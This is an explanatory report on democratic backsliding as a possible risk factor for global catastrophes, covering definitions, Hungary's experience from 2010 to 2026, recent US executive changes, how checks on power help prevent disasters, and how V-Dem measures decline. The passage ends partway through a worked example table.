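# Democratic backsliding as a risk factor for global catastrophes

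## What democratic backsliding is, and what it means to call it a risk factor

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic institutions in an existing democracy. Today, elected leaders do most of it. They win office fairly, then take control of the courts, electoral commissions, broadcasters and other bodies that could limit or remove them, usually over several years and mostly by lawful means. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 countries were moving away from democracy at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and that there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies.

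Political scientists study backsliding mainly for its effects on the people who live through it. A smaller group of researchers, mostly concerned with humanity's long-term future, also worry that governments with weakened institutions handle dangers badly, making pandemics, wars, climate change, and accidents or misuse of advanced AI more likely or worse. If they are right, backsliding is what they call a "risk factor" for global catastrophes.

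### What counts as backsliding

Accounts of democratic backsliding usually start with the definition in the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), which describes it as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of institutions on which an existing democracy rests. Under this definition, there must be a democracy to begin with, and people who hold state power must do the damage. They can include a president, a monarch or a general, but not a foreign invader.

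This definition is broad enough to include coups. Bermeo sorted backsliding into six varieties. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: open-ended military coups, "executive coups" in which an elected leader suspends the constitution (as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992), and blatant fraud on election day. The other three had persisted or become more common: coups whose leaders promise early elections, gradual manipulation of elections long before polling day, and what Bermeo named executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens checks on the executive step by step, mostly by legal means. Checks on the executive are courts, legislatures, elections, auditors, independent agencies, the press and civil society, to the extent that they can limit, expose or remove a leader.

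Other scholars focus on slow, internal backsliding. *Global Challenges to Democracy*, by Roberts, Bunce and colleagues, concentrates on leaders and parties that compete within a democracy and then use its institutions against it, rather than on armies or insurgents that attack from outside. From here on, "backsliding" has that narrower sense, which excludes coups. The distinction matters in practice because opponents of a coup can point to a date when something visibly illegal happened. Aggrandizement gives them no such moment, since each step is backed by a vote or an elected official's decree.

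Autocratization is the broader term and covers any move away from democracy, from any starting point. If a junta closes the last independent newspaper in a country that has never held a fair election, that is autocratization but not backsliding, because there was no democracy to slide from. However, the V-Dem Institute, the Gothenburg research group that publishes the *Democracy Report*, treats the two words as synonyms in its news releases, and its count of 44 countries includes established autocracies that have grown harsher. *Defining Key Concepts*, a guide from IFES, an organisation that advises on elections, warns that the label "backsliding" on its own can group very dissimilar cases together.

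Democratic backsliding starts when the winners of an election use their office to make sure they cannot lose the next one. This is different from governing badly. A government may run up ruinous debts, severely underfund its public health service or leave a climate treaty while courts can still overrule it, journalists can embarrass it and voters can dismiss it. Backsliding is also different from an election win by a party that many people detest. Roberts and colleagues use Adam Przeworski's definition of democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections", and some people will always be dismayed by the result. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won Turkey's 2002 election resoundingly and democratically. His government was backsliding in 2014 when it gave the justice minister power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges. Within six months, by Bermeo's account, more than 3,000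 sitting judges had lost their posts.

Many cases are harder to judge, because established democracies routinely rewrite their electoral and media laws and a bad purpose is hard to prove. Some of the institutions under attack have protected corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners, and the people attacking them sometimes sincerely want a more inclusive democracy and have large majorities behind them. A workable test is whether a change makes the government harder to check or replace, whatever the change's supporters intend.

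### From liberal democracy to closed autocracy

Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, distinguish four types of regime that a country can slide through, from most to least democratic. A liberal democracy has free and fair elections, and its laws, courts and legislature limit the elected government and protect individuals and minorities. An electoral democracy also has free and fair elections, with enough freedom of speech and association to make them meaningful, but weaker limits on those in power. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for its leader and legislature, but harassment, irregularities or restrictions on parties and the press keep them from being free and fair enough to make it a democracy. In a closed autocracy, the chief executive or the legislature does not face a multiparty vote.

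The analysis site Re: Russia reports that V-Dem counted 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies in 2025. The remaining 31 countries were liberal democracies, with about 7% of the world's people. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy that year, for the first time in over half a century.

The line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy matters most in practice because it separates voters who can dismiss their government from voters who mostly cannot. But a country can slide a long way without crossing the line, as the American case shows, or cross it with very little change. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* reports that one version of the classification moved Zambia up to electoral democracy in 2005 because of a tiny change in its score.

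Two other terms, personalist rule and totalitarianism, cut across the four types. Personalist rule concerns who holds power. One leader controls appointments and major decisions, and no party, army or institution can check that leader. This can happen in a closed autocracy or an electoral one (Vladimir Putin's Russia still holds multiparty elections). A backsliding democracy may also move towards personalist rule well before it stops being a democracy, as its leader gains control of the party and government agencies. Totalitarianism concerns how far power reaches. A totalitarian regime seeks to control nearly all of social life through ideology, surveillance and terror, as Stalin's Soviet Union did. It is the most extreme form of closed autocracy, and most closed autocracies fall well short of it.

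Most regimes that result from backsliding fall short of totalitarianism. Bermeo found that the autocracies that replaced failed democracies became shorter-lived and less authoritarian, on average, between the 1950s and the 2000s. This difference is easy to overlook because the gravest arguments about the long-term future are about totalitarianism, while the evidence on backsliding comes from countries like Turkey, Hungary and Ecuador.

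### Risks and risk factors

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms human well-being on a global scale. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, notes that the term has no single precise definition and that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction.

Existential catastrophe is a narrower category, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) distinguishes three forms: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. On Ord's definition the loss must be permanent, so a totalitarian regime that could never be overthrown would qualify even if it killed far fewer people than a plague, while a plague that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

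Researchers usually sort such risks by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. Ord borrowed from public health a way to study what contributes to several risks at once. Epidemiologists measure the ill health due to each disease, but they also estimate how much less there would be if nobody smoked, because smoking contributes to several diseases without being one itself. Ord's main example for humanity is war between great powers, which could raise the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI. *Existential risk factor*, an entry in an online reference work of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), defines the term as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls its opposite a security factor. The idea also applies to lesser catastrophes, so this report uses "risk factor" for any condition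 that raises the probability or severity of catastrophes, whether or not it is one itself.

A risk factor can increase the danger at several points. Suppose the owner of a block of flats stops paying for safety inspections. No fire starts that day, but faulty wiring now goes unrepaired, so a fire becomes more likely. Tenants wedge the fire doors open and nobody objects, so a fire that does start reaches more floors. And if the insurer has cancelled the policy because there is no inspection certificate, the residents have no money to rebuild. In a 2020 paper on defences against human extinction, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg called the corresponding defences prevention, response and resilience.

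Backsliding could in principle weaken each of them. A regulator who fears dismissal may overlook a careless laboratory, local officials who fear the central government may withhold news of an outbreak, and a leader whom nobody can remove may persist with a failed recovery plan. How often these things happen is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for each hazard. Backsliding may not always increase risk, either. Ord allowed for variables that raise existential risk over one part of their range and lower it over another, and political openness might be one of them.

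Autocracy may therefore make a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a war worse, and it may itself be a catastrophe if it became worldwide and permanent. Someone can accept either claim without accepting the other.

### Where the claim comes from

The second of those roles has the longer history. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković), the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treated totalitarianism as a danger in its own right, alongside the book's chapters on nuclear war and biological weapons. He worried above all that a future totalitarian regime might never fall. Caplan was writing about the complete loss of democracy. With the notion of a risk factor, Ord's book made it possible to argue that a partial and reversible loss could matter to humanity's prospects too, by making other dangers harder to manage.

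By 2020 the careers advice group 80,000 Hours was listing protecting liberal democracy as a possible priority for longtermists, people who give great moral weight to how the far future goes. Nobody had worked out in much detail how high a priority it should be, or why. Barnes and Buhl (2021) began this work in *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*. They split democracy into seven features, rather than judging it good or bad for the future as a whole, and asked how more or less of each feature might affect seven intermediate goals, meaning goals that someone might pursue now to improve the long-term future.

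| Feature | Meaning | Goals it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive democracy | Elections are free, fair and competitive, and losers leave peacefully | Avoiding great power conflict; economic growth; preventing authoritarianism |
| Accuracy | The voting system turns voters' preferences faithfully into seats and offices | Avoiding great power conflict; wider moral concern; preventing authoritarianism |
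| Responsiveness | Policy follows voters' preferences | Avoiding great power conflict; wider moral concern; preventing authoritarianism |
| Participation | People vote, and take part in other ways | Avoiding great power conflict; intellectual progress; economic growth; preventing authoritarianism; building effective altruism |
| Voter competence | Voters are well informed and decide well | Wider moral concern; preventing authoritarianism; building effective altruism |
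| Liberalism | Rule of law and individual rights limit the government | Avoiding great power conflict; intellectual progress; wider moral concern; preventing authoritarianism; building effective altruism; containing dangerous information (for the worse) |
| Inclusion | Those whom decisions affect have a vote where they are able to use one, and their interests count | Avoiding great power conflict; economic growth |

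The goal of preventing authoritarianism bears most directly on backsliding. Barnes and Buhl gave several reasons to care about it. A malevolent ruler might lock humanity into a terrible state of affairs, which is close to Caplan's fear. Authoritarian leaders might also be less competent at dealing with other existential risks, such as those from new technology. This last reason is the simplest version of the claim that backsliding is a risk factor, and Barnes and Buhl offered it as a possibility, without data.

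It is useful to consider the seven features of democracy separately because backsliding does not lower them all together. Executive aggrandizement weakens liberalism, and strategic manipulation of elections weakens competitive democracy, but turnout may hold up throughout. Responsiveness may even rise for a time if a majority of voters wants the courts brought under control. Barnes and Buhl point out that a society in that position cannot be both fully responsive and fully liberal. A finding that free speech helps science, for example, is therefore more clearly relevant to backsliding than a finding about turnout.

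Not all the links favour more democracy. Free speech and open research can spread knowledge of how to make a weapon. If voters were keener on war than their leaders, a more responsive government would fight more. Barnes and Buhl tentatively concluded that the long-term future would go best with voter competence as high as possible and the other six features between 5 and 9 out of 10. They gave competitive democracy a 7.

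Those scores are guesses, and Barnes and Buhl called the framework preliminary. They made it in about three weeks as a starter project during an internship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and they were "pretty sure" they had got some things wrong. They drew on familiar theories, such as the idea that democracies rarely fight one another, but did not test the links, so the framework is best read as a list of links to check.

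Three kinds of evidence can help check this claim. The first is comparisons between democracies and autocracies, such as which of them lost fewer people in an epidemic. There are many such studies, but democracies also tend to be richer, and a gap between Denmark and Eritrea is a poor guide to what would happen if Denmark's courts lost some of their independence. The second is studies of change within countries, which test the claim more directly because they follow the same state before and after its institutions weaken. But these studies have fewer cases, and the economic crisis that brought a strongman to power may also have cut hospital budgets. The third is arguments about situations nobody has yet observed, such as a government using advanced AI to make itself impossible to remove. These arguments can draw only on mechanisms and partial analogies, so past data can't support a confident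 estimate.

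## How elected leaders remove checks on their power, and what is lost

Winning an election gives a leader influence over judges' careers, state advertising and the rules of the next election. Winners may turn this temporary advantage into a permanent one, a danger Roberts and colleagues call the "winner's dilemma." Leaders who try this usually target the same institutions: courts, media, the civil service and oversight bodies, electoral rules, and civil society. The order varies and the steps overlap, but they tend to target courts early because an independent court can strike down later measures.

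### Hungary from 2010

Hungary went through every step. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. A country report by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, attributes the win to a political scandal in 2006 and the financial crisis of 2008, which had turned voters against the previous government.

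The new government began with the Constitutional Court. In 2010 it gave itself the power to nominate judges without opposition support, and took away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and spending. It then raised the number of judges from 11 to 15, lengthened their terms from nine years to 12, and let parliament choose the court's president instead of the judges. For ordinary judges, it cut the retirement age from 70 to 62. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) describes this as a way to force out senior judges, and the EU's Court of Justice found the cut unlawful in 2012. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who had publicly criticised the plan, lost his post at the end of 2011 with more than three years of his term left. People could still sue the government, but their cases were increasingly heard by judges the government had picked.

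A media law from the end of 2010 set up a council to regulate broadcasters and publishers, and Fidesz nominated all five members for nine-year terms. Businesspeople close to the party bought private outlets, which the state supported with advertising. Orbán loyalists took over 80% of outlets, according to *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026). A government that controls most of the news loses less support when it does unpopular things, because fewer voters hear about them. That may be why media censorship is the most common tactic among the 44 autocratizing governments that Nord and colleagues list, with 32 of them using it.

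Leaders who control the civil service and oversight bodies can more easily reward supporters with public money. A 2010 Hungarian law let ministries dismiss officials without giving a reason, until the Constitutional Court, which Fidesz had not yet filled with its appointees, struck it down the following year. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025. Scheppele writes that he never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle during that time, however visible the corruption.

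A law of December 2011 then changed the electoral rules. It cut parliament to 199 seats, redrew the districts and introduced what Hungarians call winner compensation. If a candidate wins a district by 5,000 votes, nearly all of those surplus votes count again towards the party's national list, helping it win more seats. The Nation's *Hungary and the End of Politics* points out that many of the rules had respectable models, such as British first-past-the-post districts, but that no other country combined them all. The government also made it easy for the groups most likely to support it to register and vote from abroad. The *2015 Hungary Report* (Ágh, Dieringer and Bönker, 2015) adds that the government kept amending the law without consulting anyone. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45% of the vote and kept its two-thirds majority, though only by a single seat, as Freedom House noted.

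Pressure on civil society in Hungary came mostly later. A 2017 law required groups with foreign funding to register as foreign-funded, and another law that year forced the Central European University to move to Vienna. The government also handed many public universities to foundations run by its allies, and in 2023 it created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence. Such measures leave fewer people with the money, staff and standing to organise against a government or document what it does.

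According to the Center for American Progress' *COVID-19 in Hungary* (2020), Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, controlled every nominally independent institution by autumn 2019. Even so, the opposition won Budapest's city hall that October. Fidesz had tilted elections heavily in its favor but had not fixed the results in advance.

*Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) describes two ways Fidesz prepared for losing an election. It gave the heads of courts and oversight bodies terms that ran well past the next election, and it placed about 35 areas of policy, including taxation and family policy, under "cardinal laws" that only a two-thirds majority can change. Scheppele found that the budget rules could also be used against a new government. Parliament had to pass a budget by 31 March each year, and every budget needed the consent of a three-member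 Fiscal Council. Two Fidesz appointees on the council could therefore block a new government's budget, and a president chosen by Fidesz could then dissolve parliament.

### The 2026 election and the attempt to undo it all

Fidesz lost the election on 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a new party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, which won 141 of the 199 seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that the result was almost the reverse of the 2022 result. Each time the winner had 54% of the vote and about 70% of the seats, so Tisza benefited from the same rules that had magnified Fidesz's victories. Turnout was 79%, up from about 70%.

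Voters could therefore still remove the government after 16 years, despite the backsliding. But Magyar needed more than an ordinary majority to change the cardinal laws or escape the budget trap.

Magyar used his two-thirds majority quickly. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which rules out Orbán's return to the job. On 13 July the 17th amendment to the constitution ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. It also brought back an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the 15. The same amendment restored the court's power to review tax and budget laws, shortened the list of cardinal laws and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto. In August parliament elected András Baka, the judge who had lost his post in 2011, as president. Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's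 new president* (2026) reports that he was the only candidate. OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), from a Warsaw research institute, adds that the government replaced the managers of the public broadcaster and suspended its news programmes for several days, running an apology for past propaganda in their place.

Many people who had opposed Orbán disliked the method. Human Rights Watch objected that the public had only five days to comment, that the constitution already had a procedure for impeaching a president, and that the age limit resembled Fidesz's treatment of judges in 2011. An impeachment would have gone to the Constitutional Court, which Polt led by then. The amendment also bars people who have served 12 years from standing for parliament, which by Gizińska's count excludes 22 of the 52 Fidesz members. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank,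 argued that the EU had not made any of these removals a condition for releasing the money it was withholding from Hungary.

Some of the changes make Magyar's own government easier to check, since they let a court review its budgets. The removals are more troubling, because any later party with two-thirds of the seats can cite them to justify dismissing a president or a judge. Much depends on the next constitution. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, reports that on 4 December the government published a bill to create a 40-member body to draft it. The governing party would name 10 members and the opposition groups in parliament six, with most of the rest coming from smaller parties, civil society groups, law faculties and legal bodies. The public can comment on the bill until 15 January, and a referendum is to follow.

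According to research that Scheppele cites, 90% of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture in the past thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years. Estimates of how long a country stays exposed to the dangers of weak checks should therefore include the years after the leader's defeat.

### Disputed steps in the United States

Since January 2025, President Donald Trump has brought several American oversight bodies and agencies under closer presidential control. His administration argues that Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one elected president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president. On this view, a law that stops the president from dismissing them leaves unelected people governing without supervision. Critics reply that Congress protected these officials from dismissal so that they could investigate or regulate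 without fear of the White House.

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments. He gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the law required. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

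The civil service changes reach many more people. On his first day back in office, Trump revived a plan to move career officials who influence policy into a category without the usual protections against dismissal. His personnel office estimated this would cover about 50,000 posts. The administration said it needed to be able to remove officials who performed badly or obstructed an elected president's policies, while unions feared a return to hiring and firing based on loyalty. In July 2025, the Supreme Court let agencies go ahead with separate plans for mass layoffs while lawsuits over those plans continued.

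The clearest ruling concerns independent agencies. In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles competition and consumer protection. The ABA Journal reports that he gave no cause, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. It held that the limit on removing commissioners violates the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that only officials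 whom the president can remove stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". When the Court let the firing stand for the time being in 2025, the three liberal justices dissented, citing the text of the law and the 1935 precedent.

The majority limited its ruling when Roberts named the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as an office that does not necessarily hold executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). He did not extend this to agencies such as the one that polices workplace discrimination. On the same day, the Court ruled against the administration in the case of Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case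 before Trump fired her.

*Slaughter* makes the government harder to check by removing a constraint inside the executive branch, but it leaves Congress, the courts and elections with the powers they had. Its effect will depend on whether presidents replace commissioners over policy, which would make regulators follow the last election as the Court's majority wanted, or for investigating the president's friends, which would leave regulators unwilling to investigate anyone important. Scheppele regards the second Trump term as a far more serious episode of autocratization than the first. Nord and colleagues agree that Congress's limits on the president weakened sharply in 2025, but they found that elections had so far held up.

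### What checks do for safety

People usually defend courts and a free press on grounds of liberty or fairness, but these institutions also help a country avoid and survive disasters in four practical ways.

Checks on power help leaders find out about failures. Their staff are their main source of this information but often have good reasons to keep quiet, while journalists, auditors and opposition politicians have reasons to make failures public. This outside scrutiny also gives staff more reason to report problems themselves, because an official who expects a problem to appear in the newspaper does better to tell the leader first.

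Checks also allow a country to replace a failing leader. In May 1940, after a botched campaign in Norway, so many of Neville Chamberlain's own side withheld their support in a House of Commons vote that he resigned two days later, and Winston Churchill took over peacefully in the middle of a war. An unchecked leader who makes a comparable mistake can stay in office, and may persist with the mistake because admitting it would be dangerous. Replacement does not guarantee improvement, since voters and parliaments sometimes dismiss a competent leader for bad luck.

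Expert advice is reliable only if experts are protected from political punishment. The Soviet census of 1937 counted about 162 million people, several million fewer than Stalin's public claims implied, in part because so many had died in the famine of the early 1930s. Stalin suppressed the results and had the leading statisticians arrested, and the police shot several of them. The next census, two years later, reported 170 million. Few backsliding governments go nearly this far, but the threat of dismissal can also discourage experts from reporting unwelcome findings.

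Finally, checks make a government's promises believable. Suppose a ministry asks farmers to report sick animals and promises to pay for every animal it destroys. A farmer who can take the ministry to court has more reason to report than one who must rely on the minister's goodwill. Checks also affect whether outsiders trust a government. From December 2022 the EU withheld money from Hungary over corruption and doubts about the independence of its courts, and in May 2026 it agreed to release €16.4 billion if Magyar's government restored the institutions that could guarantee the money was used properly. A ruler without checks can still earn a reputation for keeping promises, but can break them once that reputation is no longer useful.

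### Growth seen from space

The loss of information is hard to measure because leaders and officials have reasons to hide their own bad news. The economist Luis Martínez got around this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) by using satellite measurements of the light each country gives off at night. Light tends to increase as the economy grows, and governments cannot alter the satellite record as easily as their own growth figures.

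Martínez compared reported GDP with light at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using Freedom House's ratings to measure how democratic or autocratic each country was. For the same increase in light, more autocratic governments reported more GDP growth. His estimates imply that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%, so an economy that grew by 2% might be reported as growing by 2.7%.

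Light and income could be related differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration, such as a larger oil industry or a different mix of urban and rural areas. Martínez tested many such explanations, and the gap remained. It was also larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating, which is hard to explain by oil or geography. For example, very poor countries can lose cheap World Bank finance if they report too high an income, and the gap appeared only after countries had passed the income limit for it.

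The study has limits. Night light is a rough measure, and the satellites of that period could not register differences among the brightest city centres. The 35% is an estimate for the autocratic end of the scale and doesn't show that any particular government misreported its figures. It also comes mainly from differences between regimes, not from backsliding within them. Leaders may also have had more accurate figures than the ones their governments published, though sometimes they know that they do not. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who then ran the Chinese province of Liaoning and later became prime minister, told the American ambassador that China's local GDP figures were "man-made". He preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans.

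### The famine of 1959–61

During China's great famine, the leaders themselves relied on false harvest figures, at least at first. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged China's farms into huge communes and announced that harvests would soar. Local officials competed to please their superiors and feared being labelled "rightist", so they reported that harvests had soared. In early 1959 the government put the 1958 grain harvest at 375 million tonnes, but the later official figure was 200 million.

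The false reports did harm because the state used them to set quotas for the grain it took from villages to feed the cities and pay for imports. The state took about 40% of the 1959 harvest, which was only about 170 million tonnes, and exported about 4 million tonnes. When villages could not meet their quotas, officials often concluded that peasants were hiding grain, and searched for it.

The truth might have got through in July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the exaggerated reports and the damage they were doing. Mao dismissed him and started a campaign against people who thought like him. Local officials then had even less reason to admit to a shortage, and the worst year of the famine followed.

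Bad weather, the diversion of farm workers to steelmaking and wasteful communal kitchens contributed to the famine alongside false reports. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared put the deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million and found that, in the famine years, death rates were higher in places that produced more food per head. They attribute this to a procurement system that took larger shares from productive regions and could not adjust when harvests fell short of expectations. Even honest local officials would therefore have struggled to correct the problem in time, though exaggerated harvest reports made the expectations much less accurate.

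The economist Amartya Sen drew partly on this case when he argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, rich or poor. Elections and opposition parties give a government a strong incentive to prevent mass starvation, and a free press reports early where people are going hungry. India had a terrible famine in Bengal in 1943 under British rule and none on that scale after independence, although it stayed very poor. Sen also quotes Mao, who admitted in 1962 that without democracy the leadership could not understand what was happening below.

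The main objection is that elected governments have presided over famines. The political scientist Olivier Rubin cites cases such as Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where governments that had won multiparty elections responded late to severe hunger. Defenders can answer that these were weak democracies, or that too few people died for the hunger to count as famine. Both answers have some force, but using them against every counterexample would make the thesis true by definition. The objection does little to weaken the more modest claim that free media and contested elections make very large famines much less likely, since no famine in a democracy has come close to China's death toll.

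The thesis also doesn't extend to chronic malnutrition, which democracies have often tolerated. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, led to more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. A famine is sudden and visible, so journalists can report it and voters can punish the government for it. Chronic malnutrition develops slowly and attracts less news coverage. If that difference holds for other dangers, checks should help most with emergencies that people can see developing, and less with slow or unfamiliar ones.

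### Limits on power and the capacity to act

The Chinese state in 1959 was strong enough to collect grain from hundreds of thousands of villages, which is part of why its mistake was so deadly. But no one could stop Mao or safely tell him that he was wrong.

Limits on a leader's power are separate from state capacity. Limits restrict what a leader can do without the consent of others. Capacity is the state's ability to get things done, such as collecting taxes, staffing clinics, inspecting factories and delivering supplies to a remote district. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann similarly distinguished a ruler's freedom to act without negotiation from a state's ability to carry out decisions across its territory. Denmark has strong limits and high capacity. Malawi in 2002 had some limits on its leaders but little capacity, which may explain its slow response to hunger better than any failure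 of democracy does.

Weak limits on leaders and bad governance often go together. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How to halt democracy erosion*, which summarizes an expert survey of governance in 137 developing and transition countries between 2021 and 2023, reports that nearly all of the 45 worst-governed states were autocracies and that efficient autocracies were rare. This comparison cannot show whether weak limits caused the bad governance or whether poverty and war caused both.

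Backsliding can also weaken checks on power and state capacity at different speeds. A leader can take over a court in a single parliamentary session, while a health service may run for years on the equipment and working habits it already had. When Magyar's ministers took office, Scheppele reports, they found hospital air-conditioning systems that were 15 years old on average, some of them more than 40. Orbán's government had met little effective resistance since 2010, so he had plenty of power to repair the hospitals but little reason to fear the consequences of neglecting them. Researchers who compare how countries coped with an epidemic or a flood have to separate the effects of checks from those of state capacity. Otherwise they may credit checks with what money and trained staff achieved, or blame democracy for the failings of a poor state.

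## How analysts measure democratic decline

Researchers need to score checks on government to study whether weaker checks make disasters worse, but official facts are of limited use. Hungary's Constitutional Court had more judges in 2012 than in 2009 but was much less able to restrain the government, so counting judges would wrongly suggest a stronger check. Someone who knows the country has to assess how the court works in practice. Most statistical studies of democracy and its effects therefore rely on expert opinion, and the largest source is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy).

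### From expert answers to scores

V-Dem asks experts multiple-choice questions about particular institutions in particular years, such as whether the legislature would investigate a minister who broke the law. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes how the answers become scores.

V-Dem tries to recruit at least five experts per question for each country and year, and averaged 5.1 in the latest round. About 85% are academics. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, though V-Dem makes exceptions where local experts would be in danger or could not be independent. It turns away people with close ties to a party or government, and it keeps the names of its current experts secret.

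In one question, V-Dem asks experts to rate election violence by people outside the government on a five-point scale, from 0 (widespread violence with many deaths or refugees) to 4 (none). A 2 means limited outbreaks for a day or two in a small part of the country, and a 3 means a few isolated acts and no deaths. Two experts who remember an election the same way may still choose different answers because one is stricter. If V-Dem simply averaged the answers, a country's score would depend partly on how strict its experts were.

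V-Dem corrects for differences in how strictly experts rate countries by using an item response model, a statistical method from educational testing. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate Peru, and year after year Ana gives it a 2 while Ben gives it a 3. The model estimates that Ana is stricter. If Ana then gives Bolivia a 2, the model places Bolivia higher than it would if the 2 had come from Ben. It also gives less weight to experts whose answers are erratic.

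Scores are easier to compare across countries when many experts have rated the same cases, but most experts rate a single country. V-Dem has therefore persuaded several hundred experts to rate more than one. It also invites experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, which require no local knowledge. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between countries is still too small to make scores fully comparable, so they add further statistical adjustments. Comparisons of one country over time depend less on these steps, because many of the same experts rate the earlier and the later years.

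Each question gets a score with a range of uncertainty, which is wider when experts disagree or when there are few of them. V-Dem's ranges usually cover 68% probability, rather than the 95% common in other sciences, so about a third of the true values will lie outside them even if the model is right. V-Dem then combines the scores for related questions into indices from 0 to 1. It repeats the calculation hundreds of times with different plausible values for each score, so that the final index reflects the uncertainty in the scores.

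### The Liberal Democracy Index

V-Dem's best-known index, the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), combines two measures. The first, the Electoral Democracy Index (here E), covers elected officials, clean elections, the right to vote, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The second, the liberal component (L), is the simple average of three indices: legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and equality before the law together with individual liberty.

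V-Dem calculates E as the midpoint between a weighted average of its five parts and the product of the same five parts. In the average, a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. An independent press, for example, is still worth something where many people cannot vote. In the product, a single score near zero brings the whole result close to zero. This reflects the idea that universal suffrage is worth little if the government invents the vote totals. V-Dem combines the two methods because its researchers found both ideas convincing.

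They combined E and L in the same spirit:

LDI = 0.25·E^1.585 + 0.25·L + 0.5·E^1.585·L

The first two terms raise a country's score for E or L alone, and the last term raises it further when the country has both. The exponent is chosen so that a country with an E of 0.5, roughly the minimum for an electoral democracy, and a perfect L of 1 gets an LDI of exactly 0.5.

Suppose a country has an E of 0.80 and an L of 0.85. E^1.585 is then about 0.702, and the LDI is 0.176 + 0.213 + 0.298, or about 0.69. The governing party packs the courts and stops parliament from questioning ministers, but elections, the press and associations stay as they were. L falls to 0.65, and the LDI falls by 17%, to 0.176 + 0.163 + 0.228, or about 0.57.

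The same loss of checks lowers the LDI less where elections are already bad. If E had been 0.30, the fall in L would have lowered the LDI by about 0.06 instead of 0.12. This makes sense for a measure of democracy but is awkward for the study of disasters, because a court that can stop a reckless project is useful whether or not elections are fair. A fall of 0.12 in the LDI can also come from censorship in one country and a captured parliament in another, and these need not have the same effect on an epidemic or a war. Researchers interested in a particular check do better to use the index for that check.

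### When a decline counts as an episode

V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries comes from a separate rule, which Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, set out. An episode starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in E in a single year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. Its final year is the last one with a fall of at least 0.01 before any of the following happens:

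- E rises by 0.03 or more in one year.
- E rises by 0.10 or more over five years.
- Five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01.
- The country becomes a democracy.

The five years roughly match an electoral cycle. V-Dem Institute's *get_eps*, the documentation for the software that applies the rule, still gave the same thresholds in 2025, and Nord and colleagues mention only small adjustments since then. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2024) used this method to identify 680 episodes of movement towards or away from democracy between 1900 and 2019.

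An invented series shows how the rule works:

| Year | E | Change | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.80 | | Starting level |
| 2017 | 0.78 | −0.02 | Possible start of an episode |
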